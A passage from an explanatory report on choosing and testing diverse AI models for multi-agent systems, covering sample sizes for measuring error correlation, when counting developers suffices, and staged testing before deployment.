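The number of questions matters more. For a correlation near 0.5, the margin of error is roughly ±0.1 with 200 questions and ±0.05 with 1,000. A few hundred questions are enough to show that two models are nearly identical, but not to detect a difference as small as the 0.07 that Chen found between same-developer and cross-developer pairs. A designer with only a small test may do better to rely on the count and the published averages than on a noisy measurement.

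The questions also have to resemble the real work. No set of questions can reveal a shared data centre or the risk of a suspended account, so a list of developers and hosts is better for identifying those.

Measuring diversity is worth the effort when several models answer the same question, as in a panel of judges, and the designer has to choose among candidates with the same count. C²-MAS's 165 teams are the extreme case. Measurement is also worthwhile when a shared mistake would be serious, because models counted as distinct can still make the same mistakes, as text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 do.

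Most organisations could use both a count and a measured score, at different stages. Reid and colleagues recommend testing multi-agent systems in steps that gradually increase the possible harm, and combining several kinds of evidence. A designer could first count models and developers to find obvious dependence on one supplier, then measure shared errors in simulations before the system affects anyone. Once the system is running, records of its real failures are better evidence than either, if someone checks enough of its work to notice when every agent was wrong.
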